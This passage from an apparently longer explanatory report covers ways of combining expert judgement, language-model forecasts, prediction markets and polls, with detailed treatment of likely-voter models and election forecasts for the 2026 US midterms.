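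They also simulated a distribution shift with everyday pictures that became much noisier halfway through each run. A version that learned only from the latest 50 cases immediately began to consult more experts, and it still predicted every majority verdict. But predictions were scored against the majority verdict, so a mistake that all the experts shared would count as a success.

*Incorporating Experts' Judgment into Machine Learning Models* (Park, Megahed and colleagues, 2023) gives the expert's judgement more weight as a case becomes less like the training data. Its main example is a company that bids for IT contracts. The company's salespeople know that a higher price lowers the chance of winning. The model's predictions fit this at ordinary prices, but at prices higher than any in its training data, the predicted chance of winning became erratic or even rose.

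The method predicts what the price would normally be, given the other features of the deal. If $k$ is the distance between the actual and the expected price, the weight on the expert is

$$w = 2\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha k}} - \frac{1}{2}\right),$$

and the final forecast is a linear pool with that weight. The weight is 0 for a deal at the expected price and approaches 1 for a very unusual one. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast it rises. With $\alpha = 2$ and a distance of 0.5, the weight is 0.46. If the model gives a 70% chance of winning and the salespeople's rule gives 10%, the forecast is 42%.

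The idea is sensible, but the results don't show that it improves forecasts. The accuracy figures below are for gradient boosting, one of the two model types Park and colleagues used. Closeness measures how well the predictions follow the experts' rule, where 1 is a perfect match.

| | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, with expert rule | Closeness, model alone | Closeness, with expert rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
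| 4,695 IT deals | 93.0% | 86.2% | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 credit applications | 76.1% | 73.6% | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Park and colleagues count this as a success because a combined measure of accuracy and closeness to the experts' judgement went up. That measure increases when the method agrees with the experts, whether or not they are right, and Park and colleagues explicitly don't assess whether they are. In tests on artificial data, the method matched or slightly improved the accuracy of the gradient boosting model, but the expert rule in those tests had the same form as the function that generated the outcomes. Overall accuracy also can't show whether the method helped with the unusually expensive deals it was designed for.

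### Adjusting a model for a new population

An expert's knowledge should be most valuable when an organisation moves a model to a population with no outcome data at all, such as a shop chain's first foreign market. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, tested a procedure for this situation, which they call model-assisted judgmental bootstrapping:

1. The expert chooses a case from the old population that resembles the new one.
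2. The old model makes a prediction for that case.
3. The expert adjusts the prediction to fit the new case.
4. The analyst collects many of these estimates and trains a new model to predict them.
5. The new model makes the forecasts from then on.

The last two steps are judgmental bootstrapping, a technique from around 1960. A model of an expert's estimates usually does as well as the expert or slightly better, probably because it applies the same rule without the expert's random errors.

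In the experiment, 1,440 people in the United States estimated the average daily high temperature for each month in three cities. One city was in the US, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed. In the control condition, people relied on their own knowledge. In the other condition, they first chose one of 18 large US cities and saw a model's curve of its temperatures. Nobody received feedback. Hardy and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each person's twelve estimates and used it as the bootstrapped model.

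| City to predict | Average error, unaided | Average error, with US model | Total reduction with bootstrapping too |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the US | 14.5°F | 9.7°F | 4.7°F |
| Elsewhere in the northern hemisphere | 15.9°F | 12.5°F | 4.1°F |
| Southern hemisphere | 17.9°F | 15.9°F | 3.3°F |

The US model helped everywhere, but it helped less in new cities that were less like the old ones. Bootstrapping, by contrast, had no clear benefit for US cities and helped most in the southern hemisphere. Its effect was modest, averaging about 0.6°F for people who had the model. Averaging each person's estimates for neighbouring months worked about as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from smoothing out noise.

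Hardy and colleagues also checked whether people's adjustments improved on the curve they had chosen. For US cities, the adjustments made the predictions worse, so people would have done better to copy the curve. In the southern hemisphere, the adjustments made little difference on average. But the tenth of participants who did best on a weather quiz greatly reduced the error there, presumably because they knew to reverse the seasons. Their adjustments made little difference in the rest of the northern hemisphere and slightly worsened the predictions for US cities.

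This analysis was exploratory, and the participants were not professional forecasters. Still, the result fits Meehl's example well. The reversal of the seasons is a large, specific fact that the US model lacks, and only people who knew it could improve on the model. When there was no such fact, even the most knowledgeable people made the predictions slightly worse.

### How people combine forecasts in practice

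Companies have provided similar evidence for decades, because planners routinely adjust the sales forecasts from their software. In a 2009 study, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues examined more than 60,000 such forecasts from four companies. Adjustments improved average accuracy at three of the four. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Planners were also much less successful at raising forecasts than at lowering them, which suggests that they were too optimistic.

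A planner who makes a large change usually has a reason, such as a promotion that the software doesn't know about. A small change is more likely to be a reaction to noise. Hardy and colleagues cite a 2007 recommendation by Fildes and Goodwin to discourage small adjustments, which would save time without harming accuracy.

Medical experts also have trouble combining a model's predictions with their own evidence. In an experiment published in 2023, Agarwal and colleagues asked radiologists to assess chest X-rays with or without an AI model's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, which shows that they had useful information the model lacked. The AI predictions did not improve their assessments on average. They helped when the model was confident and did harm when it was uncertain.

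Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with those of an ideal Bayesian and found two mistakes. The radiologists gave the model's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading, and they treated the two as independent, although both were based on the same image. Given these mistakes, the researchers calculated that it would usually be better to assign each case to either a radiologist or the model than to have a radiologist use the model's prediction.

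Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reached a similar conclusion in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. One explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

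Results vary widely around the average, and the meta-analysis covers experiments from before mid-2023, when AI was much weaker than it is now. Comparing the combination with the better of the two sources is also a demanding standard, since an organisation may not know in advance which source is better. People often do better with AI assistance than alone. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which a language-model assistant improved people's forecasts even when its instructions made it overconfident.

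These results seem to conflict with those of Kerrigan and colleagues, whose combinations beat both sources, but the methods of combining differed. Kerrigan and colleagues collected the person's label separately and used a formula with weights based on measured error rates, whereas the radiologists had to weigh the model's prediction in their heads. This suggests that organisations should ask experts for their independent opinion and use a formula to combine it with the model's prediction.

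A formula for combining sources can't help much if one source is far better than the others. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared how well people and language models predicted the success of new ventures. Averaging the best person's predictions with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a correlation of 0.67 with the results, lower than the model's own. Every larger group the study tried also did worse than that model.

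### Language models combined with markets and crowds

Forecasters of public events often have a strong forecast to start from, such as the price in a prediction market. People in these markets trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. Can a language model add useful information to that price?

Language models have become good forecasters. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, although the human forecasts dated from 2024.

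Beating the market is harder. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) points out that ForecastBench gives participants the market price along with each market question. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the benchmark's market reference, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on its index without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes to it lowered their scores on average.

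A forecast that is worse than the market's can still improve it. Let $g$ be the market's forecast, $f$ the model's, and $y$ the outcome (1 or 0). If the analyst moves a share $\lambda$ of the way from the market to the model, the error changes from $g-y$ to $(g-y)+\lambda(f-g)$. Tiwari and colleagues show that the average squared error is lowest at

$$\lambda^* = -\frac{\text{average of } (f-g)(g-y)}{\text{average of } (f-g)^2}.$$

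The best share is positive if the model tends to be below the market when the market is too high, and above it when the market is too low. Suppose the market's Brier score is 0.076, the average in the numerator is −0.008 and the average in the denominator is 0.04. The model's own Brier score is then 0.100, much worse than the market's. But the best share is 0.2, and moving the market's forecast a fifth of the way towards the model's lowers its score to 0.0744.

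Their experiment had a similar result. They used four open models from 2024 and 2025 without internet search, and learned the weights only from questions that had already been resolved. The table compares their result with two tests from *AIA Forecaster* and one test of a conventional statistical football model from *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026). All the scores are Brier scores, but the football score covers three outcomes, so it is on a different scale.

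| Test | Best single source | Mixture | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,974 questions from markets, crowds and time series (Tiwari and colleagues) | Existing forecast, 0.0757 | 0.0732 | 3.4% better |
| 322 questions from busy markets, each at five dates (*AIA Forecaster*) | Market, 0.111 | 0.106 | 4% better |
| 76 market questions from ForecastBench (*AIA Forecaster*) | Language-model system, 0.075 | 0.079 | 5% worse |
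| 2,660 Italian football matches (*Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*) | Betting market, 0.572 | 0.572 | None |

The gains are small. The first row's reduction of 0.0025 in the Brier score is what a forecaster would gain by removing a constant error of five percentage points. The 95% interval for that improvement is 1.8% to 4.9%, which excludes zero. On a later set of 1,173 questions, the gain was almost as large, but its interval included zero.

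The third row is less discouraging than it looks. Its score of 0.075 matches the system's score when the market price was in its prompt. Without the price, the system scored 0.085, and the market alone scored 0.097. The system had therefore already combined the two sources successfully, and the mixture added the price a second time.

The gain also depends on how much information the existing forecast contains. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the mixture improved the score by about 7% on INFER, a crowd forecasting platform, and by 5% on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. On Polymarket, where people bet real money, the improvement was under 1% and could have been due to chance. Across markets and crowds, the total weight on the language models fell from 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the fewest participants to 0.03 in the quarter with the most.

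Prediction markets shouldn't always get most of the weight. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) compared 16 weekly markets on US flu hospitalisations with FluSight, an ensemble of forecasts from disease modellers. The mixture of the two with the best Brier score put all the weight on FluSight. Sixteen related markets from one flu season are too few to be conclusive, but they show why an analyst should estimate the weights from past results in the same field.

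## Likely-voter models in the 2026 US midterms

Every election poll depends on a classifier, called a likely-voter model, to estimate which respondents will vote, because many will not. This matters most in midterms, the elections for Congress held halfway through a president's term. Since 1992, midterm turnout has averaged 30% below that of the preceding presidential election (Michigan Public, 2026). The model's usual inputs are whether respondents say they will vote, whether they voted before, and characteristics such as age and party. Pollsters train it on earlier elections, for which official records show who voted but not whom they voted for. They then use it to predict the electorate in the coming election, which Pew Research Center, quoted by Political Wire (2016), called "a population that does not yet exist".

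Some models apply a cut-off. The polling firm J.L. Partners (2025) used stated intention and past voting to pick 797 likely voters out of 1,296 registered ones. Other models give each person a probability of voting and weight their answers by it. According to Cowan's *The Likely Voter Screen* (2026), the New York Times/Siena poll takes four fifths of this probability from a turnout score based on party, demographics and past voting, and one fifth from the person's stated intention. The pollsters also lower the probabilities a little, because people who answer surveys vote more often than people who don't. Another firm, Cygnal (2026), scored respondents on behavioural and psychological questions and put 39% in its highest turnout group and 15% in its lowest.

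### How the rule changes the lead

In this invented poll, 1,000 registered voters have each named a party:

| Respondents | Democratic | Republican | Turnout in earlier elections | Turnout this time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will definitely vote, voted in last midterm | 250 | 200 | 90% | 95% |
| Will definitely vote, did not vote then | 95 | 55 | 60% | 85% |
| Less sure, voted in last midterm | 85 | 115 | 70% | 45% |
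| Less sure, did not vote then | 110 | 90 | 20% | 20% |

The 1,000 respondents favour Democrats by 8 points overall. A pollster who counts only those who say they will definitely vote gets a Democratic lead of 15 points (345 to 255), and one who counts only those who voted in the last midterm gets a lead of 3 points (335 to 315). Weighting each group by its turnout in earlier elections gives a lead of 7.7 points.

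The true result is 10.5 points, because eager newcomers turn out in unusually high numbers and many reluctant regulars stay at home. This is concept shift, since people with the same answers and voting record now have a different chance of voting. Overall turnout rises only from 67.5% to 68.5%, so correcting the model for the new base rate would not help.

Real polls in September 2026 differed almost as much. Cowan compared the Democratic lead among all registered voters with the lead among likely voters in the same polls:

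| Poll | Registered voters | Likely voters | Who counts as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov | 8 | 15 | Will definitely vote, or already voted |
| Marquette Law School | 8 | 13 | Absolutely certain to vote |
| Strength In Numbers | 8 | 12 | Will definitely vote |
| Strength In Numbers | 8 | 10 | Turnout model |
| New York Times/Siena | 7 | 8 | Mostly a turnout model |

YouGov's rule excluded everyone who said they would "probably" vote. Of the people in that group who had voted in 2024, 64% had chosen Donald Trump and 36% the Democrat Kamala Harris, so excluding the group raised the Democratic lead. Cowan called the 15-point lead misleading because most people who say they will probably vote do so. The objection was reasonable, but Democrats won the national House vote by about 14 points.

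### The size of the miss

In *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, written for Pew Research Center, Keeter (2026) found that polls got the direction of the election right but understated the Democrats' margin. Keeter compared three polling averages against nearly complete vote counts in 27 races for senator or governor, and against an estimate of the national House vote.

G. Elliott Morris, a data journalist whose newsletter Strength In Numbers has its own poll, calculated in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026) that Democrats beat their polling averages by an average of 3.5 points. The typical miss since 1998, in either direction, is about 2.8 points. The error was larger on the generic ballot, which asks people which party they support for the House. Those polls had Democrats ahead by about 9 points in the last three weeks.

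The worst errors were in individual states. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, compared final averages with the votes counted by the next day:

| Race | Final average | Result | Error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Senate | Democrat by 2.6 | Democrat by 12.1 | 9.5 |
| Texas, governor | Republican by 2.3 | Democrat by 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Georgia, Senate | Democrat by 8.6 | Democrat by 18.0 | 9.4 |
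| North Carolina, Senate | Democrat by 11.0 | Democrat by 19.6 | 8.6 |
| South Carolina, Senate | Republican by 2.6 | Democrat by 4.4 | 7.0 |

Morris found that Democrats beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. If the direction of each error were an independent coin toss, they would do that well only about 0.2% of the time. The polls therefore shared a cause of error, and averaging more of them could not have removed the error it produced.

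*Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild 2026, Axios) rates the 2026 polling miss as worse than 2016's and similar to 2020's, while Morris ranks it fourth, behind 2020, 1998 and 2016. Rothschild used only the national House vote, which Democrats were then on track to win by 13 points, compared with 8.9 in the final polling average. The 2016 national polls did fairly well, overstating Hillary Clinton's popular-vote lead by only a point or two, but there were serious errors in individual states. Morris averages over individual races as well as the generic ballot, which probably explains why 2016 looks worse in that ranking. Both rankings can be right, though Rothschild concedes that presidential years make an imperfect comparison.

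### The case against the turnout models

Morris argues that most of the miss came from turnout models, and that pollsters had reached the right people but misjudged which of them would vote. The evidence comes mainly from comparing the Strength In Numbers poll with The Voter Poll, a survey of people who voted in 2026.

Morris's poll weights its sample of adults so that their recalled 2024 votes match the actual result, a Trump win by 1.5 points. Among respondents who said they would definitely vote in 2026, Harris voters outnumbered Trump voters by 5.2 points. The gap in The Voter Poll was about 5 points. The definite voters in Morris's poll favoured Democrats by 15.2 points in September and October, close to the result of about 14.

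The two surveys also agree on how many people changed sides:

| Vote in 2024 | Definite voters before the election (Democratic–Republican) | The Voter Poll (Democratic–Republican) |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | 97%–2% | 97%–2% |
| Trump | 9%–89% | 7%–91% |
| Did not vote | 70%–22% | 71%–25% |

The Voter Poll's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of turnout. If Harris and Trump voters had turned out in their 2024 proportions, Democrats would have led among them by about 4 points. Harris voters instead outnumbered Trump voters by 5 points, so the lead was about 10. Turnout therefore added about 6 points, more than the error on the generic ballot. Including people who did not vote in 2024 brings the lead closer to 14.

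This is good evidence that a sample could contain the right people, but it comes mostly from one pollster. Morris acknowledges that the comparison of 2024 votes would not reveal a shortage of Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats. The table suggests there was no such shortage. However, The Voter Poll is also a survey, and if switchers avoided both, the two would agree and both be wrong. Both also rely on people's memory of how they voted. The agreement doesn't show that "definitely" is the right cut-off either, because some less certain people surely voted too.

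Morris also reports that the models that relied most on past voting seem to have done worst. A ranking by Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, complicates this. It covers final polls in six close Senate races:

| Pollster | Races polled | Average error, points |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | 6 | 2.10 |
| AtlasIntel | 6 | 2.42 |
| YouGov | 5 | 3.98 |
| InsiderAdvantage | 4 | 4.88 |
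| Emerson | 4 | 7.15 |

The Times/Siena poll came first even though its September method took four fifths of each turnout probability from a model. That model used party and demographics as well as past voting, so it could have captured some of the Democrats' advantage. But luck must have helped, because with the sampling errors that Times/Siena reported, even a perfect turnout model would miss the margin by about 3.6 points on average. Six races are too few to show which kind of model was better.

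### Rival explanations

*Non-response.* Polls in 2016 and 2020 disproportionately missed Trump supporters. Keeter reports that Democratic supporters were more likely than Republican ones to take pre-election surveys. On its own, this would have made the polls too favourable to Democrats, but the 2026 polls underestimated them. Non-response could explain the miss only in a subtler form, such as too few switchers responding, or if pollsters overcorrected for it.

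Polls underestimated Trump in three presidential elections in a row, and many pollsters responded by weighting their samples to match the country's party balance or its last presidential vote, so overcorrection is plausible. Rothschild cites a Pew analysis which found that nearly 70% of national polls used such weighting in 2024. *Poll results depend on pollster choices as much as voters' decisions* (Clinton, 2024) showed that simple, defensible weighting choices could move a single poll's margin by 8 points.

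The effect depends on which people the pollster weights. Matching all adults to the 2024 result puts the right number of Trump voters in the sample, and a turnout model can then estimate how many will vote again. Matching likely voters to that result assumes that the 2024 electorate will return. In 2026 this would have underestimated Democrats by roughly the 6 points calculated above. In October, the Washington Post warned that this could happen if turnout among Trump voters collapsed. This explanation overlaps with Morris's, because a pollster who weights likely voters this way has in effect chosen a turnout model.

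Weighting by past vote can also bias a poll when people misremember or misreport their vote. Suppose some disillusioned Trump voters now say they didn't vote in 2024. The pollster finds too few Trump voters and gives extra weight to those who still report voting for him, who are probably more loyal. The poll would then understate Democrats even among all adults, and no turnout model could correct that error.

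Some people decide after the last polls. AAPOR's *Polling Accuracy*, a guide from the American pollsters' professional association, lists late deciders among the usual causes of error. Costas Panagopoulos, a political scientist at Northeastern University, raised the same possibility with Newsweek before the vote. Late decisions were probably not the main cause nationally, because in Morris's data the definite voters already favoured Democrats by about the final margin weeks before election day. Late swings could still have enlarged the errors in particular states.

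Turnout is the best supported of these explanations, if it includes the decision to weight likely voters to the 2024 result. How much each cause contributed to the miss remains uncertain.

### What pollsters knew before the vote

Signs of unusual Democratic turnout appeared months before the election. In a July survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 39% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans had thought a lot about the election. At a similar stage in 2022, Republicans had been slightly more engaged than Democrats. In a spring poll that Michigan Public reported, 61% of Democrats were very enthusiastic about voting, compared with 53% of Republicans and 47% of Trump voters.

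Strength In Numbers' *Likely voters lean more Democratic for November's midterms* (2026) reported in July that the people most likely to vote leaned more Democratic than the public. In the previous five election cycles, likely-voter polls had typically leaned more Republican than polls of all registered voters. A model trained on those cycles would have shifted the 2026 numbers in the wrong direction.

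Enthusiasm adds less to stated intention to vote than it seems to, because the same respondents report both, and those who enjoy answering political surveys may overstate them. The signals from one 2026 poll were also mixed. PBS News' *Poll gauges voter enthusiasm for both parties a week before election* (2026) reported an 8-point Democratic lead among likely voters, while Montanaro and Moore (2026), in *Democrats still poised to make gains, but poll shows warning signs*, treated lagging enthusiasm in key groups as a reason to expect smaller gains.

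Election results are more independent evidence, because they don't depend on who answers surveys. In November 2025, Democrats won the governorships of New Jersey and Virginia by more than the polls had suggested. Newser's *Pollsters Didn't See the Democratic Wave Coming* reports that many pollsters had used models based on recent elections with low Democratic turnout. According to the pollster Angela Kuefler, the most accurate New Jersey polls used the 2017 electorate, from Trump's first year in office, as their template. Those polls had the Democrat, Mikie Sherrill, winning by 12 or 13 points, while AtlasIntel had her ahead by 1.

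Turnout in Michigan's 2026 Democratic primary was about 40% higher than in any earlier statewide Democratic primary there, the pollster Steve Mitchell said in the Washington Examiner's *Why the polls got it so wrong in two major Democratic primaries*. Democrats had also done well in special elections. But few people vote in primaries and special elections, and those who do are unusually engaged, so a pollster can't simply apply turnout patterns from these elections to a midterm.

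Early voting removes part of the prediction problem because pollsters don't have to guess whether someone who has already voted will vote. People had cast millions of votes by 13 October, according to NPR's *Polls are a snapshot, and other helpful things to remember* (2026). YouGov counted respondents who had already voted as likely voters. Official counts of early votes are harder to interpret because they can show that many of a party's registered supporters have voted, but not how they voted or whether they would otherwise have voted on election day.

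Pollsters differed in how they used this evidence. YouGov adopted two new definitions of a likely voter in October. Its *Democrats lead by double digits in each of the two new ways* (2026) reported a larger Democratic lead under both definitions than the 8-point lead among registered voters. Other pollsters gave stated intention a small fixed weight or feared missing Trump voters again.

Five days before the vote, *Every way the polls could be wrong, in one chart* (Morris, 2026) listed possible errors in both directions. Weighting by past vote might understate Democrats' support, while sampling too few Trump voters from Republican areas might overstate Democrats' lead by about a point. Morris declined to predict which way the polls would err. That was probably right at the time, but it meant the evidence of high Democratic turnout widened the expected error without moving the estimate.

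### Why stated intention could fail in another year

Believing people who said they would definitely vote worked in 2026 because the enthusiasm gap between the parties matched a real gap in turnout. If one party's supporters are more enthusiastic but no more likely to vote, the same rule will exaggerate that party's lead. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, warned before the election that people are bad at predicting their own behaviour and tend to report what they hope to do.

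In an earlier Pew Research Center study, records of past voting improved the estimates. Pew tested models on the 2014 House elections, using a 3-point Republican lead as the benchmark. When Pew used estimated turnout probabilities as weights, a logistic regression without voting records gave Democrats a 2-point lead, and adding the records produced a tie. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, matched the benchmark with the records included.

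Past voting helped in 2014, but relying on it too heavily seems to have hurt in 2026. Each election provides only one example of how turnout can change, no matter how many people a pollster interviews, so a pollster who picks the rule that would have worked best last time is fitting a model to that one example. AtlasIntel's record shows how little can be learned from a single election. After its poor result in New Jersey, its final national poll in 2026 had Democrats ahead by 14.1 points, within a point of the outcome.

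Pollsters could instead publish results under several turnout rules, so that readers can see how much the results depend on turnout. YouGov's *Likely voters and the 'blue wave'* compared two sets of assumptions, one that implied a Democratic wave and one that implied more modest gains. However, the range of results does not account for every source of error. The September Strength In Numbers poll gave leads of 8, 10 and 12 points under its three definitions, all below the final margin.

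Once states release records of who voted in 2026, pollsters can check their turnout probabilities against whether each respondent voted. That would test Morris's explanation much more directly than comparing two surveys. However, missing data in these records can look like differences in turnout. Morris estimated from one commercial voter file that people under 30 make up only 2% to 3% of a typical partisan primary electorate in Wisconsin. Marquette Law School pointed out that the file lacked ages for nearly all of the youngest voters, so the estimate greatly understated how many of them vote.

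## Election forecasts that combine a structural model with polls

Polls can all miss in the same direction, as they did in 2026, so most forecasters combine them with evidence that doesn't depend on who answers a survey. This evidence usually comes from a structural model, which predicts an election from past results and known facts, such as which party holds the White House and which candidates are incumbents. Some researchers use a structural model alone. For example, *Forecasting the US Midterm Congressional Elections Without Poll Data* (Whiteley, 2026) presents a long-term midterm model that uses no polls. The more common design treats the structural forecast as the prior and the polls as new evidence.

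### Weighing the prior against the polls

If the errors of both sources are normal and independent, each source gets a weight of one divided by its variance. Take a structural model that predicts a Democratic lead of 5 points in the national House vote, with a standard deviation (SD) of 4, and polls that average a lead of 9, with a total error SD of 3. Then

$$\text{lead} = \frac{5/4^2 + 9/3^2}{1/4^2 + 1/3^2} = 7.6, \qquad \text{SD} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/4^2 + 1/3^2}} = 2.4.$$

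The polls get 64% of the weight, and the combined forecast is more precise than either source alone.

The result depends heavily on the polls' assumed error. Two forecasting teams estimated that Democrats needed a national lead of about 4 points to win half the House seats (Fisher, 2026, *US midterms 2026*). The last column uses that figure.

| Assumed SD of the polling average | Combined lead | Combined SD | Chance of a lead below 4 |
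|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 million |
| 2 | 8.2 | 1.8 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 7% |
| 5 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 21% |

Setting the standard deviation at 1 when it is really 3 shifts the expected lead by only 1.2 points, but it makes an outcome with a 7% chance look practically impossible.

### How ElectIt works

Ebanks, Katz and King, in *ElectIt*, forecast every House and Senate race of 2026 in three stages, each building on the one before.

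**The model alone.** The first forecast uses only what was known before the campaign. For district $i$ in year $t$, let $v_{it}$ be the Democratic share of the two-party vote. The model works with its log odds:

$$\ln\frac{v_{it}}{1-v_{it}} = X_{it}\beta_t + \gamma_D - \gamma_R + \eta_t + \omega_{it}.$$

$X_{it}$ holds facts such as past results, incumbency and the usual midterm penalty for the president's party. The two $\gamma$ terms are the personal strengths of the Democratic and Republican candidates, if they have run before. $\eta_t$ is the national movement shared by every race in a given year, and $\omega_{it}$ is a surprise in one race. Ebanks and colleagues fit the model to every House and Senate election from 1946 to 2024, then simulate the 2026 elections many times.

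The surprises follow a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. *If a Statistical Model Predicts That Common Events Should Occur Only Once* (Ebanks, Katz and King, 2023) uses the example of the Texas district of Tom DeLay, a Republican leader who regularly won by 35 points or more. In 2006 he resigned after an indictment, too late for his party to replace him on the ballot, and a Democrat won by over 8 points. An error of four or more standard deviations has a probability of about 1 in 16,000 under a normal distribution and about 1 in 200 under a t distribution with four degrees of freedom.

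The 2023 paper compared an earlier version of the model with the standard one, which has normal errors and no shared national movement, on congressional elections from 1954 to 2020:

| Test | Misses expected | Standard model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| District results outside the 99.99% interval (10,778 contests) | 1 | 61 | 1 |
| Vote in the median House seat outside the 95% interval (27 elections) | 1.4 | 20 | 0 |

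The new model's intervals were about 1.4 times as wide as the standard model's for a single district, but about five times as wide for national quantities such as the median seat. The difference is larger nationally because a shared error doesn't cancel out over 435 districts the way independent errors largely do.

The median-seat test left out one election at a time and fitted the model to all the others, including later ones. A one-election-ahead test is closer to real forecasting, because a forecast for 2018 can use only elections up to 2016. Ebanks and colleagues used this stricter test to validate ElectIt's model-only forecast. Neither test can easily detect intervals that are too wide, because a model whose 95% intervals cover exactly 95% of outcomes would have no misses in 27 elections 25% of the time, and one whose intervals actually cover 99% would have none 76% of the time.

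**Adding the generic ballot.** The second forecast gives more weight to simulations that agree with the generic-ballot polls. This example uses the invented numbers from the normal example and 1,000 simulations in five groups. Each simulation's weight is proportional to the probability that the polls would show a 9-point lead if the simulated lead were the true one.

| Simulated Democratic lead | Simulations | Weight of each | Share of the total after reweighting |
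|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 55 | 0.0003 | 0% |
| 1 | 245 | 0.03 | 2% |
| 5 | 400 | 0.41 | 37% |
| 9 | 245 | 1.00 | 56% |
| 13 | 55 | 0.41 | 5% |

The average lead rises from 5 to 7.6, as in the formula. Each simulation also contains a result for every district, so the same weights update the forecast of seats, including those that nobody has polled.

**Adding state and district polls.** In the third forecast, Ebanks and colleagues move each polled race in each simulation towards that race's polls, and move the national trend by part of the gap that those polls share. If Democrats poll 3 points above the simulation only in Texas, the gap mostly reflects conditions there, but the same gap in a dozen states is probably evidence about the unpolled districts too. A partial adjustment to the trend is sensible because state polls and generic-ballot polls can share an error, which a full adjustment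 would count twice.

Given a Democratic lead of 8.8 points on the generic ballot, ElectIt forecast on election day that Democrats would win about 54% of the two-party vote, a lead of about 8 points. *How to Prompt an Election Forecast from Scratch* (Ebanks, 2026) gave Republicans a 5% chance of keeping the House.

### Errors that polls share

A poll of 1,000 people has a sampling error of about 3.2 points on the lead. If polls had no other error, averaging 100 of them would reduce this to 0.3. But if they also share an error with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the SD of an average of $n$ polls is

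$$\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n},$$

where $\sigma$ is the sampling error of one poll. With $\tau = 3$, the SD is 4.4 points for one poll, 3.2 for ten and 3.0 for a hundred. After the first ten polls, more of them hardly help.

Polls share errors because pollsters use similar methods. They reach people through the same kinds of online panels and phone lists, weight their samples to the same census figures or past votes, and make similar guesses about turnout. Some also herd, adjusting an unusual result towards other polls or not publishing it. Herding makes polls agree more closely, so they look more precise than they are. The leads in ten independent polls of 1,000 people should vary with an SD of about 3 points. If the SD is only 1 point, herding is a possible explanation, because chance would produce so little variation less than once in 2,000 times. But weighting every sample to the same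 past vote also brings polls closer together.

Forecasters therefore estimate total error from past polling errors instead of from sample sizes. In 2018, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared 4,221 late polls with the results of 608 state-level elections from 1998 to 2014. The typical error in a candidate's share was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what the reported margins of error implied. Polls of the same race shared an average error of about 2 points, or about 4 points in the lead between two candidates.

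For the national House vote, Ebanks and colleagues report a median polling miss of 2 points in midterms since 1950, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points if the errors are normal. ElectIt's final forecast had almost the same spread, since it gave a 13% chance that the national lead would be within half a point of its central estimate. The polls had been within half a point of the result in three of the 19 midterms, or 16%. The actual lead of about 14 points was about two standard deviations above the forecast. A miss that large in the Democrats' favour should happen about 3% of the time, which counts against the model but is not enough to reject it.

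Errors are also shared between races, which affects the chance of winning a majority more than anything about a single race. *Forecasting elections using compartmental models of infection*, a 2018 study, simulated the 2016 presidential election first with independent errors in each state, then with errors correlated between demographically similar states. Correlating the errors made a win for Donald Trump about four times as likely.

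Some forecasts still treat races as independent. PollyVote's *Who will be president?* does this when it converts expert ratings of each race into probabilities and simulates the results. With 100 evenly matched seats, independent simulations would put a party's total between 40 and 60 about 95% of the time. FiftyPlusOne, a forecasting site whose model Morris designed, warns that such a method makes a 40-seat swing look essentially impossible, although one happens every decade or so.

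FiftyPlusOne's own simulations add a separate error for the whole country, each chamber, each region and state, each group of demographically similar House districts, and each race. To find the size of each error, Morris ran the model on every election since 2006 using only the information available at the time. This produced about 100,000 errors, one for each seat in each week, but they come from only about ten elections, and the national component has just one value per election. FiftyPlusOne allows for the small number of elections by using a t distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are elections.

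### The 2026 forecasts compared

It would be too soon to judge a forecast on all 470 races five days after it gave its last probabilities, but control of each chamber was soon clear. Democrats won both, with 255 to 260 House seats. The table gives the final forecast chances of a Democratic majority. The first row comes from the polling firm Focaldata's *US midterm elections 2026* (2026). Most of the other figures come from Morris (2026), *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, published on 5 November.

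| Forecast | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Focaldata | 99% | 67% |
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket (prediction market) | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi (prediction market) | 94% | 75.5% |
| The Economist | 92–93% | about 50% |
| Split Ticket | 92–93% | – |
| VoteHub | 89% | – |
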